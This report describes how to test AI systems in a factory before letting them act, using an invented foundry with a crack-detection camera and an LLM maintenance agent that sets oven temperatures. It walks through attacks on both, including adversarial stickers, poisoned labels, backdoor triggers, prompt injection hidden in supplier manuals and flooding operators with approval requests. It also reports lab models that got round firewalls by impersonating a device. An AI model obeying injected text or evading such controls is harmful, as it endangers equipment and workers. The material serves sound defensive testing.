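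An invented production line at a foundry that makes metal brackets illustrates each stage. A camera photographs each casting and sends its result to a PLC, which opens a reject gate if the casting has a crack. Sound castings get a powder coating and pass through a curing oven at 180°C. The coating cures properly between 170°C and 190°C and discolours above 205°C. An independent cut-out turns off the burner at 230°C. A maintenance agent, built on a language model in a vendor's cloud, reads the historian, technicians' notes and suppliers' manuals. It writes work orders and may change the oven's set point, for example to ease the load on a worn burner until its next service.

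| Stage | Tester | Evidence | Pass criterion | Published basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List components and permissions | Control engineer, with the vendor | Inventory of models, data sources, accounts and permissions | Every data source has an owner and every permission a reason | CISA |
| Map network paths and remove unnecessary ones | Network security tester | Record of every connection tried, before and after removals | Only approved connections succeed | CISA, in part |
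| Choose attacks | Security tester, process engineer and safety engineer | List of attacks, with a pass criterion for each | At least one attack aims at every serious harm | CISA, MITRE |
| Test the camera's model offline | Independent machine-learning tester | Results for the same castings with and without stickers | A designed sticker hides no more cracks than a plain one | Palindrome Technologies |
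| Test the agent with simulated tools | Independent machine-learning tester | Log of what the agent read and every command it tried to send | No harmful command in 300 different attacks | Palindrome Technologies |
| Use real controllers and a simulated oven | Control engineer and security tester | The PLC's log and the simulated temperatures | No command from the agent's server takes the oven past its limits | CISA |
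| Run in the plant with write-back disabled | Operators and control engineer | Comparison of the changes the agent proposed with those staff made | No command reaches the PLC, and engineers can explain every odd proposal | Palindrome Technologies |
| Enable write-back in stages | Operators, with the plant manager's approval | Record of every change, alarm and manual override | Four weeks and 50 changes without an unexplained rejection by the PLC | Palindrome Technologies |

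### Listing components and closing network paths

CISA recommends an inventory of all AI components and anything that relies on them. For the camera, the control engineer lists the model file, the training images and the company that labelled them. For the agent, the engineer lists the exact version of its language model, its document sources, the tools it can use and the account it logs in with. They also record who can change each data source. Outsiders can influence two of the agent's three sources, because suppliers write the manuals and contractors add maintenance notes.

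CISA also advises plants to log the AI under a different identity from people and ordinary machines. An installer in a hurry might give the agent an engineer's login instead. The agent would then have all the engineer's permissions, and an investigator could not tell whether the agent or the engineer had changed the oven's temperature.

The network tester first reviews the firewall settings and listens passively to network traffic, which sends nothing to the controllers. During a planned stop, the tester tries connections from a computer with the same network position and permissions as the agent's server.

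Diagrams of a control network do not always show every route into it. *Attack and Defense in OT*, by the security consultancy NVISO, describes a test in which an engineering computer was on both the office and control networks. The testers found it by reading descriptions in the company's computer directory, then logged in with a stolen password. From there they could have changed the PLCs' settings. In another test, they found a shared folder that needed no login and contained the password of a highly privileged user. A tester on the bracket line should look for computers on both networks and for passwords in open shared folders.

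Suppose the agent's server can connect to five things but needs only three: the historian, the vendor's cloud and the oven's PLC. The plant removes the routes to the other two, the camera's PLC and a shared engineering folder, and the tester tries all five again. The oven's PLC should accept changes to the set point from this server and refuse all others, including changes to the alarm limits. Staff should also keep the PLC in run mode as much as possible. *Secure programming techniques for PLC*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, recommends this because program mode makes it easy to alter the control program.

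### Choosing attacks with MITRE ATLAS

The engineers first list what they want to prevent, which on the bracket line is cracked brackets reaching a customer, a spoiled batch, a fire or a stopped line. ATLAS is little help here because, although it lists financial, reputational and several other harms, it has no separate entry for damaged equipment. CISA suggests using ATLAS alongside the office-network version of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, but the ATT&CK version for industrial control systems would suit a factory better.

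The security tester then looks for ways to cause each harm. ATLAS labels every attack technique with the kinds of AI it applies to and its maturity. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in tests of realistic systems, and "realized" ones in real attacks. The table matches possible attacks on the bracket line to techniques in the July 2026 version of ATLAS.

| Attack on the line | ATLAS technique | Maturity |
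|---|---|---|
| A supplier puts a sticker on a cracked casting | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Demonstrated |
| A contractor labels cracked castings as sound | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized |
| A spot of light activates a backdoor in the camera's model | Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Demonstrated |
| A manual contains a hidden instruction to raise the temperature | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Demonstrated |
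| A manual gives a false temperature limit, with no instruction | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Demonstrated |
| An attacker uses the agent to send a set-point command | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated |
| An update to one of the agent's tools contains malicious code | Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) | Realized |
| The agent floods an operator with requests for approval | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) | Feasible |

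The maturity rating is a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant. Flooding an operator with requests has the lowest rating in the table, but it could defeat human approval, which is one of the main protections for the oven. This attack also takes little effort to test.

Testers can save effort by looking for a step that many attacks share. MITRE (2026) mapped possible attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and identified the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. On the bracket line, any attack that uses the agent to overheat the oven has to end in a set-point command, so that command deserves the most testing.

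The plant should record which version of ATLAS it used. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project also produced early scripts for imitating attacks, but these began with prompt injection against office chatbots, so a factory would have to write its own scripts for an agent that controls an oven.

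### Testing the camera's model offline

The vendor supplies a copy of the camera's model, and the plant collects castings from its own line and uses X-rays to confirm the cracks. The tester designs sticker patterns for this model and tries thousands of variations of them on stored photographs. Patterns often work less well on real parts, so the tester then prints the best few and tries them under the plant's camera and lights.

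Suppose the plant has 60 cracked castings. Each goes under the camera three times: bare, with a plain sticker, and with a designed sticker of the same size in the same place. Using the same castings each time keeps differences in how visible the cracks are from distorting the comparison.

The tester counts the castings whose result differs between the two stickers. If the pattern made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance that five changes would all turn a detected crack into a missed one would be only about 3% (0.5⁵). The plant could fail the camera on that result. Trying several patterns raises the chance of a false alarm, so the final comparison should use one pattern chosen beforehand and castings that were not used to design it.

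If the plain sticker also hides many cracks, retraining may not help. A better remedy is to send any casting with something stuck to it for manual inspection. The tester should then test the camera and the new rule together, using new patterns.

This is also the time to check a sample of the training labels and, if the vendor agrees, to run the contamination trial. The test should also cover ordinary changes. Palindrome Technologies includes changes in product mix among its test conditions, so the foundry might try a new bracket shape or castings with a different surface finish.

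### Testing the agent with simulated tools

The tester replaces the agent's real set-point and work-order tools with simulated ones, which record the agent's commands and return realistic replies but control nothing. The simulated set-point tool should sometimes reject a command, as the PLC would, because the agent may respond by trying another value or another route.

The test documents should be as untidy as the plant's own, with abbreviations and contradictory notes. CISA warns against exposing production data in test environments, so staff should first remove customer names, recipes and anything else a competitor could use.

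The tester plants both hidden commands and false information, since models that resist hidden commands may still accept false information. An automated attacker should also revise its attempts when they fail. Palindrome Technologies also recommends testing with stale data and interrupted communications. For example, the tester could freeze the oven's reported temperature at 160°C and see whether the agent keeps raising the set point.

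Before starting, the engineers define what counts as a harmful command. On the bracket line, it is any set point outside 170–190°C, or any change within that range with no reason other than the planted text. A wrong temperature limit in a work order also counts. The agent passes if it sends no harmful command and writes no such work order in 300 different attacks. If any attack succeeds, the plant fixes the weakness and repeats the test with new attacks, because the vendor may have tuned the agent to resist the old ones.

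### What 300 trials without a success can prove

If each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If an agent resists all 300 attacks, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 1%. A single successful attack would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. The plant could instead plan for 475 trials and allow one successful attack, which also gives a limit of about 1%. It has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because testers who keep adding trials until the result looks good will sometimes pass an agent whose true rate is above the limit.

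At a success rate of 1%, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An agent that handles ten jobs a day would give an attacker that many tries in four working weeks. To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over those 200 tries, the success rate would have to be under about 0.026%. Showing that would take about 11,700 trials without a success. Software could run that many trials, but few testers could devise 11,700 attacks that really differ.

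Real attempts are seldom independent, so 87% is probably too high for an attacker who leaves the same sentence in one manual. For the same reason, repeating a document gives the plant less evidence than testing a new one. If the tester uses 30 documents ten times each and the result depends entirely on the document, the plant has only 30 useful trials, and the upper limit is almost 10%. That limit applies only to attacks like those the tester tried, and someone may later invent a better one.

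No practical number of trials can show that the model alone will keep the oven safe. The plant needs limits outside the model that still hold when an attacker fools it, and testers need to attack those limits directly.

### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

According to Help Net Security, Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends four checks between an AI system and the controller. The checks reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. The settings and test commands below apply these checks to the invented oven.

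| Check | Setting | Commands to try | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 170–190°C | 169°C, 191°C, 500°C, a blank and some text | The PLC sets the oven back to 180°C and logs the attempt |
| Rate cap | 2°C in any ten minutes | One step of 5°C, then ten steps of 1°C within a minute | The PLC rejects the large step and all but the first two small ones |
| Range alarm | 176–184°C | A slow climb to 186°C | The operator gets an alarm as soon as the agent requests a value above 184°C |
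| Human approval | Any value outside 176–184°C | A request for 188°C with a false reason, after dozens of harmless requests | The set point does not change, and the operator refuses the request |

The first setting allows a much narrower range than the equipment does. The oven can reach 230°C before the cut-out acts, but the coating discolours above 205°C, so a check based only on the equipment's limits would let an attacker ruin a batch. Values inside the permitted range must also be harmless, so the engineers should cure one batch at 170°C and another at 190°C and inspect the coating before relying on the range. If both batches are sound, an attacker who controls every set point the agent sends can waste gas but probably can't spoil the brackets.

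These checks belong in the PLC, because an intruder who takes over the agent's server can switch off any check that runs there. INCIBE says the PLC must check that values entered by an operator are admissible, and Dark Reading's *New Top 20 Secure-Coding List Positions PLCs as Plant 'Bodyguards'* includes the same measure. ISA says engineers may have left it out because they tend to assume that a PLC's inputs come from a physical process and so stay within a natural range. That assumption fails when someone acts maliciously, and it doesn't apply to set points, which are not sensor readings.

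The engineers also have to decide what the PLC does after rejecting a value outside the limits. Inst Tools' *Validate HMI Input Variables at PLC Level* suggests either using a safe default or keeping the last correct value. If an attacker has already moved the oven slowly to 184°C, keeping the last value leaves it there, while a default of 180°C undoes the change. But a default lets an attacker reset the oven at any time by sending a value outside the limits. Resetting this oven would do little harm, so the default seems better.

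Limits in a PLC are much easier to test than a language model. An engineer can read the code, and the same command in the same state should give the same result every time, so the tester doesn't need 300 random trials. The tester does need to try values on each side of every limit, in each operating mode and again after a restart, because a restarted PLC may lose its record of recent changes and allow a larger step than it should.

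Human approval is less predictable. Even if operators refused all 20 harmful requests in a trial, their true error rate could be as high as 14%, so the plant should not rely on their approval to prevent a fire.

A set-point limit also fails if the temperature reading is false. If the reading stays at 150°C while the oven is at 200°C, the PLC will keep heating. Dark Reading's list includes checks that readings are physically plausible, such as comparing the temperature with the burner's gas flow. The independent cut-out, which has its own sensor, is the last protection against a fire.

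The camera has no set point, so it needs other limits. In the earlier sticker example, it normally flagged 60 of 1,000 castings, and the stickers reduced that to 33. Chance alone would rarely take the count below 38, so an alarm at that level would have caught the attack. The alarm would not catch someone who hid five cracked castings, but regular X-rays of a random sample of accepted castings would give the plant some chance of finding them.

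### Real controllers and a simulated oven

For the hardware-in-the-loop test, the plant uses a spare PLC of the same model as the oven's, with the same internal software and control program. A computer simulates the oven and sends temperatures back to the PLC. According to a Packt textbook, such an approximation of the real system is the safest place to scan and attack. The engineers should first compare the simulated oven's heating and cooling with the historian's records, since a simulation that cools too quickly could make a dangerous command look harmless.

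The tester first replays the attacks that came closest to succeeding when the tools were simulated. Then the tester bypasses the language model and sends commands directly from the agent's server, using the agent's account. This imitates both a completely fooled model and an intruder on the server. For each command, the tester records how the PLC and the temperature respond.

The tester should also disconnect the server halfway through a change. The oven should return to its normal set point, and the operator should be able to run it by hand. CISA advises owners to cover AI failures in their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. The test lets operators check whether those instructions work.

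### From observation to write-back

In the next stage, the agent receives live data and proposes set points, but the plant blocks all its commands. The block should be at the PLC or firewall, because an update could change a setting in the agent's own software. The camera records its decisions while people continue to inspect the castings and work the reject gate.

The plant might run this stage for six weeks, or longer if needed to include both a product change and a routine service. Engineers compare the agent's proposals with what staff did. They also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, as CISA recommends.

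Attacks at this stage must be harmless. For example, a tester can plant a note with an instruction to use 181°C instead of 210°C, or put stickers on marked castings and then remove those castings from the line by hand.

This stage can't reveal errors that would grow as the agent reacted to its own changes, because the oven does not respond to the agent's proposals. The simulated oven is a better place to look for them.

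Palindrome Technologies treats autonomy as a gradual transfer of authority, from advice to supervised action and then to independent action. On the bracket line, the steps could be:

1. The agent recommends a change, and a technician enters it.
2. The agent sends the change, and an operator approves it.
3. The agent changes the set point between 178°C and 182°C by itself while an operator is present.
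4. The agent uses the whole normal range, 176–184°C, on every shift. Anything outside it still needs approval.

Fifty changes without a problem are enough to move to the next step only because the PLC's limits stay in place. Even after that many, it is still possible that almost 6% of the agent's changes are bad. At each step, every shift should also practise switching the agent off.

The plant can introduce the camera in a similar way. At first, inspectors recheck all rejected castings and a large sample of accepted ones. The plant reduces the sample only if the inspectors find no more missed cracks than the agreed limit allows.

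### Safety rules near live equipment

*OT Security Notes* (2026), teaching notes from the Munich university LMU, warn that careless testing can damage equipment, stop production or hurt someone. They put safety ahead of thoroughness. NVISO advises testers to involve everyone responsible for the equipment, identify critical systems beforehand and scan for vulnerabilities only with extreme caution.

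NVISO's work shows how testers can limit the risk. After talking their way into a control room, they could have attached a device that gave them remote access to the control network. Instead, they took a photograph as proof and later installed the device with the customer's help, so that it would not disturb critical systems. Once on the network, they began by listening passively.

For the bracket line, the following rules would apply these principles:

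- The plant, vendor and testers agree in writing which devices the testers may touch and at what times.
- The safety engineer and the operator on duty can each stop the test without giving a reason.
- Testers never attack the over-temperature cut-out, the emergency stops or any other safety system while the line is running.
- Testers try every scan on a spare device before using it in the plant.
- Staff back up the PLC's program and settings before each session and compare them with the running versions afterwards.
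- Testers stop once they have proved that they could cause harm.
- Testers remove their accounts, files and stickers at the end and account for every test casting.

Testers can also introduce malware through their own equipment. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as a way into industrial networks, up from 15% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security. The category includes engineering laptops and drives supplied by vendors, so the plant should scan the testers' equipment before connecting it to a controller.

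Some tests will be too dangerous or impractical to run. NIST allows organisations to replace a security control unsuited to their OT with another measure, provided they record why, how the replacement gives comparable protection and what risk remains. A plant could treat an omitted test the same way. For example, if it has no spare PLC to test on, it might put a separate device with fixed limits between the agent and the oven.

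### Vendor access and contracts

The plant needs the vendor's permission before attacking the agent, and probably the cloud provider's. Without permission, an attack on the vendor's servers could breach the contract or break the law. Permission is easiest to get before the purchase, when the vendor still wants the sale.

CISA advises owners to define security duties in cloud contracts, including access controls, incident response and the ability to carry out audits. It also accepts proof that the vendor has carried out its own security audits. For the test itself, the foundry could ask for:

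- a copy of the camera's model, or enough supervised access to test it
- a separate copy of the agent, with simulated tools and complete logs
- the right to choose which training labels to check
- notice before the vendor changes the language model, the agent's instructions or its tools
- repairs and a retest at the vendor's expense if the system fails

The foundry can make the attack tests part of the supplier's acceptance test, so that a failure goes on the list of faults to correct before final payment. It should also forbid the supplier from training on the hidden test documents. Otherwise the next version may pass because it has learned the answers.

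A vendor may refuse to hand over its model, often for understandable commercial reasons. An independent laboratory could then test the model under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses that too, the plant can still test the network, the PLC's limits and the finished product's behaviour. The plant should then limit the agent to giving advice, since it knows less about how the agent can fail.

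### What forces a retest

A pass applies only to the system the testers examined. ETSI treats a major update as a new version that needs retesting, and CISA warns that changes in a production process can make a model less accurate. Palindrome Technologies suggests watching for changes in software, configuration, data quality and suppliers, and for operators who come to rely too much on the AI. The table lists the corresponding retests for the bracket line.

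| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the camera's model | Label check, sticker tests and hidden test images |
| Staff move the camera or change its lights | Sticker tests in the plant |
| The vendor changes the agent's language model or instructions | All tests with simulated tools, then a period without write-back |
| The agent gets a new document source | Prompt-injection and false-fact tests through that source |
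| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Network map, simulated tools and real controllers |
| Someone changes a firewall rule or adds remote access | Network map |
| Engineers change the oven's program or equipment | Every test of the PLC's limits |
| The foundry adopts a new coating | Choice of limits, test batches and tests of the PLC's limits |
| ATLAS adds a relevant technique | That technique only |

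The vendor may change a cloud-based language model without the foundry noticing. The foundry should therefore require a fixed version and replay a small set of attacks every week. If the results change unexpectedly, the foundry would have reason to disable write-back until the vendor explains the change.

The plant should also repeat the whole procedure at fixed intervals, perhaps every two years, because small changes add up. No published evidence supports two years over one or three.

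### Cost and staffing

There are few useful figures on cost. *AI ‘red-teaming’ for critical infrastructure industries*, from DNV, a company that offers such tests, says they take significant time, expertise and specialised tools but gives no amounts.

Runs on PLCBench could last up to an hour each. At that length, 300 runs on one test bench would take 12.5 days without a break, and a slow oven might need longer, so it makes sense to try most attacks with simulated tools and take only the most promising to the bench. Salaries will probably cost more than computing, since the work needs people who understand machine learning, network security, the oven and machine safety. Few small foundries employ people with all of these skills.

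Vendors could reduce the cost by testing the model and agent once for all their customers. Each plant would then test only what is specific to it, such as its network, lighting, documents and oven limits. An independent tester should check at least part of the vendor's work, because the vendor has a reason to choose attacks that its product resists.

A plant that can carry out only part of the procedure should start with the network map and the PLC's limits. NIST's recommended controls for OT reflect similar priorities, with fail-safe procedures at all three impact levels (low, moderate and high), checks on input values at moderate and high, and penetration testing only at high. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), so the levels assigned to these controls may change. For the bracket line, an engineer with a spare PLC could probably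 test the four set-point checks in a few days, and the results would still apply if the vendor later replaced the language model.

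## The case for and against making testing a condition of connection

The case for a compulsory attack test is strongest for AI that protects people or can change what a machine does, and much weaker for AI that only reads data. Few people have publicly argued for or against this exact requirement, so most of the positions below come from related disputes over machinery law, product certification and network design.

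### Arguments for a requirement

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding law on AI in machinery because a failure can injure or kill someone. In an article for Social Europe, it describes an imaginary forklift whose AI should detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. When a colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise them and the driver has to brake instead. Nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. ETUC argues that workers need to know that such systems have been properly tested. Its main concern is reliability, but an adversarial patch could cause the same failure.

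An engineer could reply that independent protection is a better safeguard against irreversible harm. The foundry's cut-out turns off the burner at 230°C whatever the agent does, so testing the cut-out protects people more reliably than testing the agent. This argument holds for the oven but not for equipment that relies on the AI for protection, such as a camera that stops a robot when someone comes near.

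Testing before connection can also find flaws while they are easier to fix. Ejona Preçi, security chief at the manufacturer Lindal Group, explains in Help Net Security's *Stop fixing OT security with IT thinking* that plants can't always stop a line for an update, and that some systems need long restarts or complex revalidation. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. A flawed system may therefore become harder to switch off the longer a plant uses it.

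AI software can be easier to replace than a controller. A vendor can update a cloud model overnight, and a plant can cut off a maintenance agent with one firewall rule. But cutting off the agent helps only if the production line still runs without it. Requiring plants to demonstrate manual operation before connection, and to practise it afterwards, might provide much of the benefit of mandatory testing for less money.

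Factories already run acceptance tests before handover, so an attack test would extend a familiar procedure. But an acceptance test ends once the agreed specification has been checked, while an attack test has no natural end because an attacker can always try something else. ISA's *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a 2025 position paper, describes the testing of machine-learning systems as complex and incomplete, with no well-established assurance regime. A buyer and a supplier can limit the test by agreeing on the attacks and pass criteria in their contract. A regulator would find this harder, because one set of rules would have to suit cameras, ovens and robots, and vendors could tune their products to any published list of attacks.

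### Reynolds's argument for zones

Scott Reynolds, who manages security and network engineering at the manufacturer Johns Manville, was ISA's president in 2025. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he argues that plants following ISA/IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits allow only communication the plant has explicitly approved, so the firewall blocks an embedded AI feature from communicating outside its zone unless the plant has allowed it.

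Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, says in the same article that AI does not fundamentally change how plants should manage security. Preçi's related view is that controlling the paths between industrial devices often matters more than controlling each device.

An IBM study cited by Food Engineering gives them some support. In it, 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for it. But the breaches were in business systems, and the article does not report how many organisations without a breach also lacked such controls.

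Reynolds is right about an important group of risks. A plant may not know that a new controller contains an AI feature that contacts the vendor's cloud, but a firewall that blocks everything unapproved will block that connection anyway. The firewall also works without anyone having to understand the model, and it keeps working after an update. The argument fails when an attack comes through something the plant has approved.

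| Event | Does it need an unapproved connection? | Would zones stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An embedded AI feature contacts its vendor's cloud | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder on the AI server tries to reach a PLC in another zone | Yes | Yes, if the rules are correct |
| A supplier puts a sticker on a cracked casting | No, it reaches the model through the camera | No |
| A contractor mislabels training images | No, the model arrives as an approved update | No |
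| A supplier's manual gives a false temperature limit | No, staff import the manual as usual | No |
| A misled agent sends a harmful set point | No, the agent has permission to change the oven | No, but limits in the PLC might |

A plant that lets its AI agent write back to production systems has deliberately opened the path that carries the harmful command. Blocking that path would stop the attack but also keep the agent from doing its job.

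Reynolds could answer that the standard requires risk assessment as well as zones, and that a careful assessor would notice that a misled agent can overheat the oven and would add limits in the PLC. That is a good defence, but it relies on someone thinking of the attack, since the standard does not mention attacks on trained models. In a position paper published during Reynolds's presidency, ISA warns that AI is vulnerable to "genuinely new forms of attack", including data poisoning and prompt injection. ISA still recommends starting with ISA/IEC 62443, which is easier to defend than the claim that little risk remains.

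The Booz Allen laboratory tests also suggest caution, because the models often found another route when a firewall blocked them. Help Net Security describes a case in which a protective relay (which trips breakers after an electrical fault) broadcast the same unanswered network request every second, and one model worked out how to impersonate the partner the relay was calling. A firewall at the edge of a zone would do little to stop an impersonator already inside. However, the models relied heavily on default passwords, so the tests are not a fair test of a plant that follows the whole standard.

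Network zones are more valuable when the equipment in them is insecure. In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023), Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari examined 45 OT product families from ten major vendors and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every family. If an intruder can easily take over most controllers within reach, limiting that reach probably prevents more harm than making the AI model slightly harder to fool.

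### Whether people would trust a pass too much

A compulsory test could become a formality. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI systems by attacking them or do closely related work. Testing often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when serious findings were difficult to act on.

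One interviewee said that on the fifth day of a test, their boss hinted that the defending team should win. Another said that testers of a weather-prediction system paused the sensors connected to its AI, and angry managers then ordered them to stop the attacks. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would target the worst.

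These interviews are weak evidence about factories. Ren and colleagues excluded two people who had tested AI for textile manufacturing, because their work concerned faulty products rather than harm to users of AI-generated content. The pressure in factories could still be similar. A foundry testing a newly installed agent has already paid for the equipment and promised customers the extra output, so few managers will welcome a failed test.

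A test at the point of connection is the kind of late testing that Ren and colleagues criticise. They recommend testing throughout development. A plant could do some of this by attacking a prototype before it signs the main contract. It could also fix the pass criteria in advance and pay an independent tester the same fee whatever the result.

The wording of the result matters too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises current practice for concentrating on flaws in models, when people, data and networks also need attention. A certificate that says only "passed" hides this limitation. It would be more honest to list the attacks the testers tried, the highest attack success rate still consistent with the results, and anything the testers left out, although managers may not read past the first line.

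### Whether a result would stay valid

Another objection is that the tested system may differ from the one that is eventually used. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) compares the versions that a developer can give to testers. Results from an early version may be obsolete after an update, and even a nearly finished version may lack some of the final safeguards. Only the released version fully represents what people will use, but testing it means waiting until people are already using it.

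A factory can partly avoid this problem by running the final agent on live data with its commands blocked, but that takes time. If the foundry repeated its six-week observation period after every change of language model, and the vendor changed the model monthly, the agent would never get write-back. The foundry would have to insist on a fixed version for perhaps a year, or accept a shorter check after each update.

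Freezing the tested version is also risky, because the foundry may postpone a security fix to avoid a retest. A sensible rule would allow urgent fixes after a short set of test attacks and limit the agent more tightly until the full test is complete.

### Cost, delay and better uses of the money

Small manufacturers would have the most trouble meeting a testing requirement. Respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats named a lack of AI-specific skills or resources as one of the biggest limits on using AI for their own defence, according to Help Net Security. Testing a factory model by attacking it requires the same scarce skills.

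The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus* (2026) that ending double assessment of machinery saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in its first year. This number is the one most likely to come up in the debate, but it is a lobby group's upper figure for duplicate legal compliance, so it is almost no guide to the price of an attack test. It does show why manufacturers are wary of another assessment.

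Testing would cost each plant less if vendors tested each product once for all their customers. If a vendor spent €100,000 on testing a camera model and sold the camera to 500 plants, the cost would be €200 per plant. A vendor with only five customers would have to charge each one €20,000 to cover the same cost, so a testing requirement could favour large vendors even if their products were no safer.

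Delaying connection for a test also means more lost production. Suppose breakdowns stop a line for 400 hours a year and a maintenance agent would cut that by a quarter. A two-month delay would then lose about 16.7 hours of production. If a successful attack would stop the line for 500 hours, the test would have to lower the chance of such an attack over the system's life by about 3.3 percentage points (16.7 / 500) to make up for the delay. Attacks on factory AI appear to be rare, so preventing lost production may not be enough to justify the test. The possibility of injuries strengthens the case for testing, as do ordinary faults that the testers happen to find.

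Delay can also reduce safety, for example if a camera that would have stopped a robot has not yet been installed. But a plant can often get part of the benefit during the test. The maintenance agent could advise technicians, and the camera could work alongside the existing guard. DIGITALEUROPE also cites a projection that the AI Act would cut AI investment by nearly 20%. The projection dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act, and concerns a much broader set of duties than one test.

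The objection that I find hardest to dismiss would be that the money should go on network separation instead.

The attackers who disrupted water utilities in 2026 needed only exposed controllers, and a plant with the same weakness should fix it before paying anyone to design adversarial stickers to test its AI. Security budgets already match the threats poorly. In the SANS survey, protection for removable media and visiting laptops fell from fourth to seventh in budget priority in a year when attacks through them rose sharply.

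Spending on attack tests and spending on network separation overlap, however, because trying connections from the AI server is part of an attack test and also shows whether the separation works. Network separation competes for money mainly with the more specialised work on models. That work matters little for a read-only system but a good deal for an inspection camera.

### Siemens and certification by vendors

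Natalia Oropeza, chief cybersecurity officer at Siemens, expects AI-specific certification to go from a competitive advantage to a condition of doing business for industrial vendors. In Help Net Security's *AI-driven threats are heading straight for the factory floor*, she compares it with functional safety rules, but warns against unnecessary bureaucracy.

Oropeza also says that security audits happen after development, so they can't catch data poisoning or model evasion. Siemens therefore attacks its own products in advance. Its testers deliberately learn only a system's basic architecture so that they think more like outsiders. She says this testing has covered the Industrial Copilot for Engineering, among other products, but gives no results. If she is right, certifiers who relied on a late audit would miss the new attacks that AI makes possible, so they would need to examine development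 and try attacks themselves.

Siemens was also among the companies that lobbied to exempt machinery from assessment under two laws, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026*. That is consistent with wanting one good certificate instead of two overlapping ones. Siemens can also afford certification more easily than a small competitor can.

Earlier industrial certificates give reason for doubt. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* disclosed 56 vulnerabilities in OT products, and 74% of the affected product families had some form of security certification. The certificates included ISASecure, according to Dark Reading's *56 Vulnerabilities Discovered in OT Products From 10 Different Vendors*. Forescout suggested that evaluators had worked within a narrow scope or focused on whether functions worked. A buyer therefore can't treat a certificate as proof that someone looked hard for weaknesses.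 Certification may still be useful, because certified products may have had fewer or less serious flaws than others.

Companies can already obtain certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations govern their AI. A vendor could be certified without ever testing whether a sticker placed in front of its camera can fool the system.

### Four possible designs

A requirement could take several forms, and a company could adopt any of them in its own purchasing rules without waiting for a law.

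| Design | Who pays | Failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Universal gate: every AI system faces an attack test before connection | Mainly the plant, with vendors paying for repairs | New attacks, later changes, and AI that staff use without approval |
| Scaled gate: the test depends on write-back and possible harm | Mainly plants with the riskier systems, and their vendors | The same failures, plus attacks on systems wrongly classed as low-risk |
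| Vendor certification | The vendor first, then its customers through prices | Stray network routes, local lighting and documents, unsafe process limits, and models the plant built itself |
| Architecture rules without red teaming | The plant, for firewalls, PLC programming and maintenance | Stickers, poisoned labels, false facts that lead to permitted actions, and mistakes in the rules themselves |

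If every AI system must be tested before connection, nobody can avoid testing by describing a product as low-risk. But a foundry would have to security-test the model used for its monthly energy report as well as the agent that controls its oven. With few qualified testers available, testing the energy model could delay testing the oven agent, and routine passes on harmless systems would encourage the box-ticking that Ren and colleagues describe.

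Architecture rules are the easiest design to keep up to date, since a limit of 190°C remains valid whichever language model the vendor uses. Their main weakness is that staff may write a correct rule but configure it wrongly. Ordinary checks, such as trying forbidden connections and sending values outside the limits, would find many of these mistakes without a red team, but they would not reveal that the camera passes cracked castings with stickers on them.

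Certification suits the parts of a system that are the same at every site, such as a camera's model, but a certifier could not know that one foundry's maintenance server has a forgotten network route to the oven.

A scaled gate makes better use of scarce testers, provided that it considers possible harm as well as write-back. It might work like this:

| System | Test before connection |
|---|---|
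| Energy-report model that reads the historian | Network connections only |
| Predictor that advises technicians on conveyor repairs | Network connections and a sample of training labels |
| Camera that rejects cracked brackets | The above, plus sticker trials on real castings |
| Agent that changes the oven's temperature | Full procedure, with most effort on the PLC's limits |
| Camera that stops a robot near people | Full procedure, including physical attacks, plus an independent safeguard |

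A predictor moves to a stricter class if a missed fault could hurt someone, as on a crane. This makes classification the weak point of the design, because vendors will prefer to call their products advisory and project managers will prefer the shorter test. The plant's safety engineer should therefore choose the class, and should initially place a system in one of the stricter classes if its write access is unknown. Based on current survey figures, that would put about half of operational AI deployments in the stricter classes at first, but a short network check would move many of them to less strict ones.
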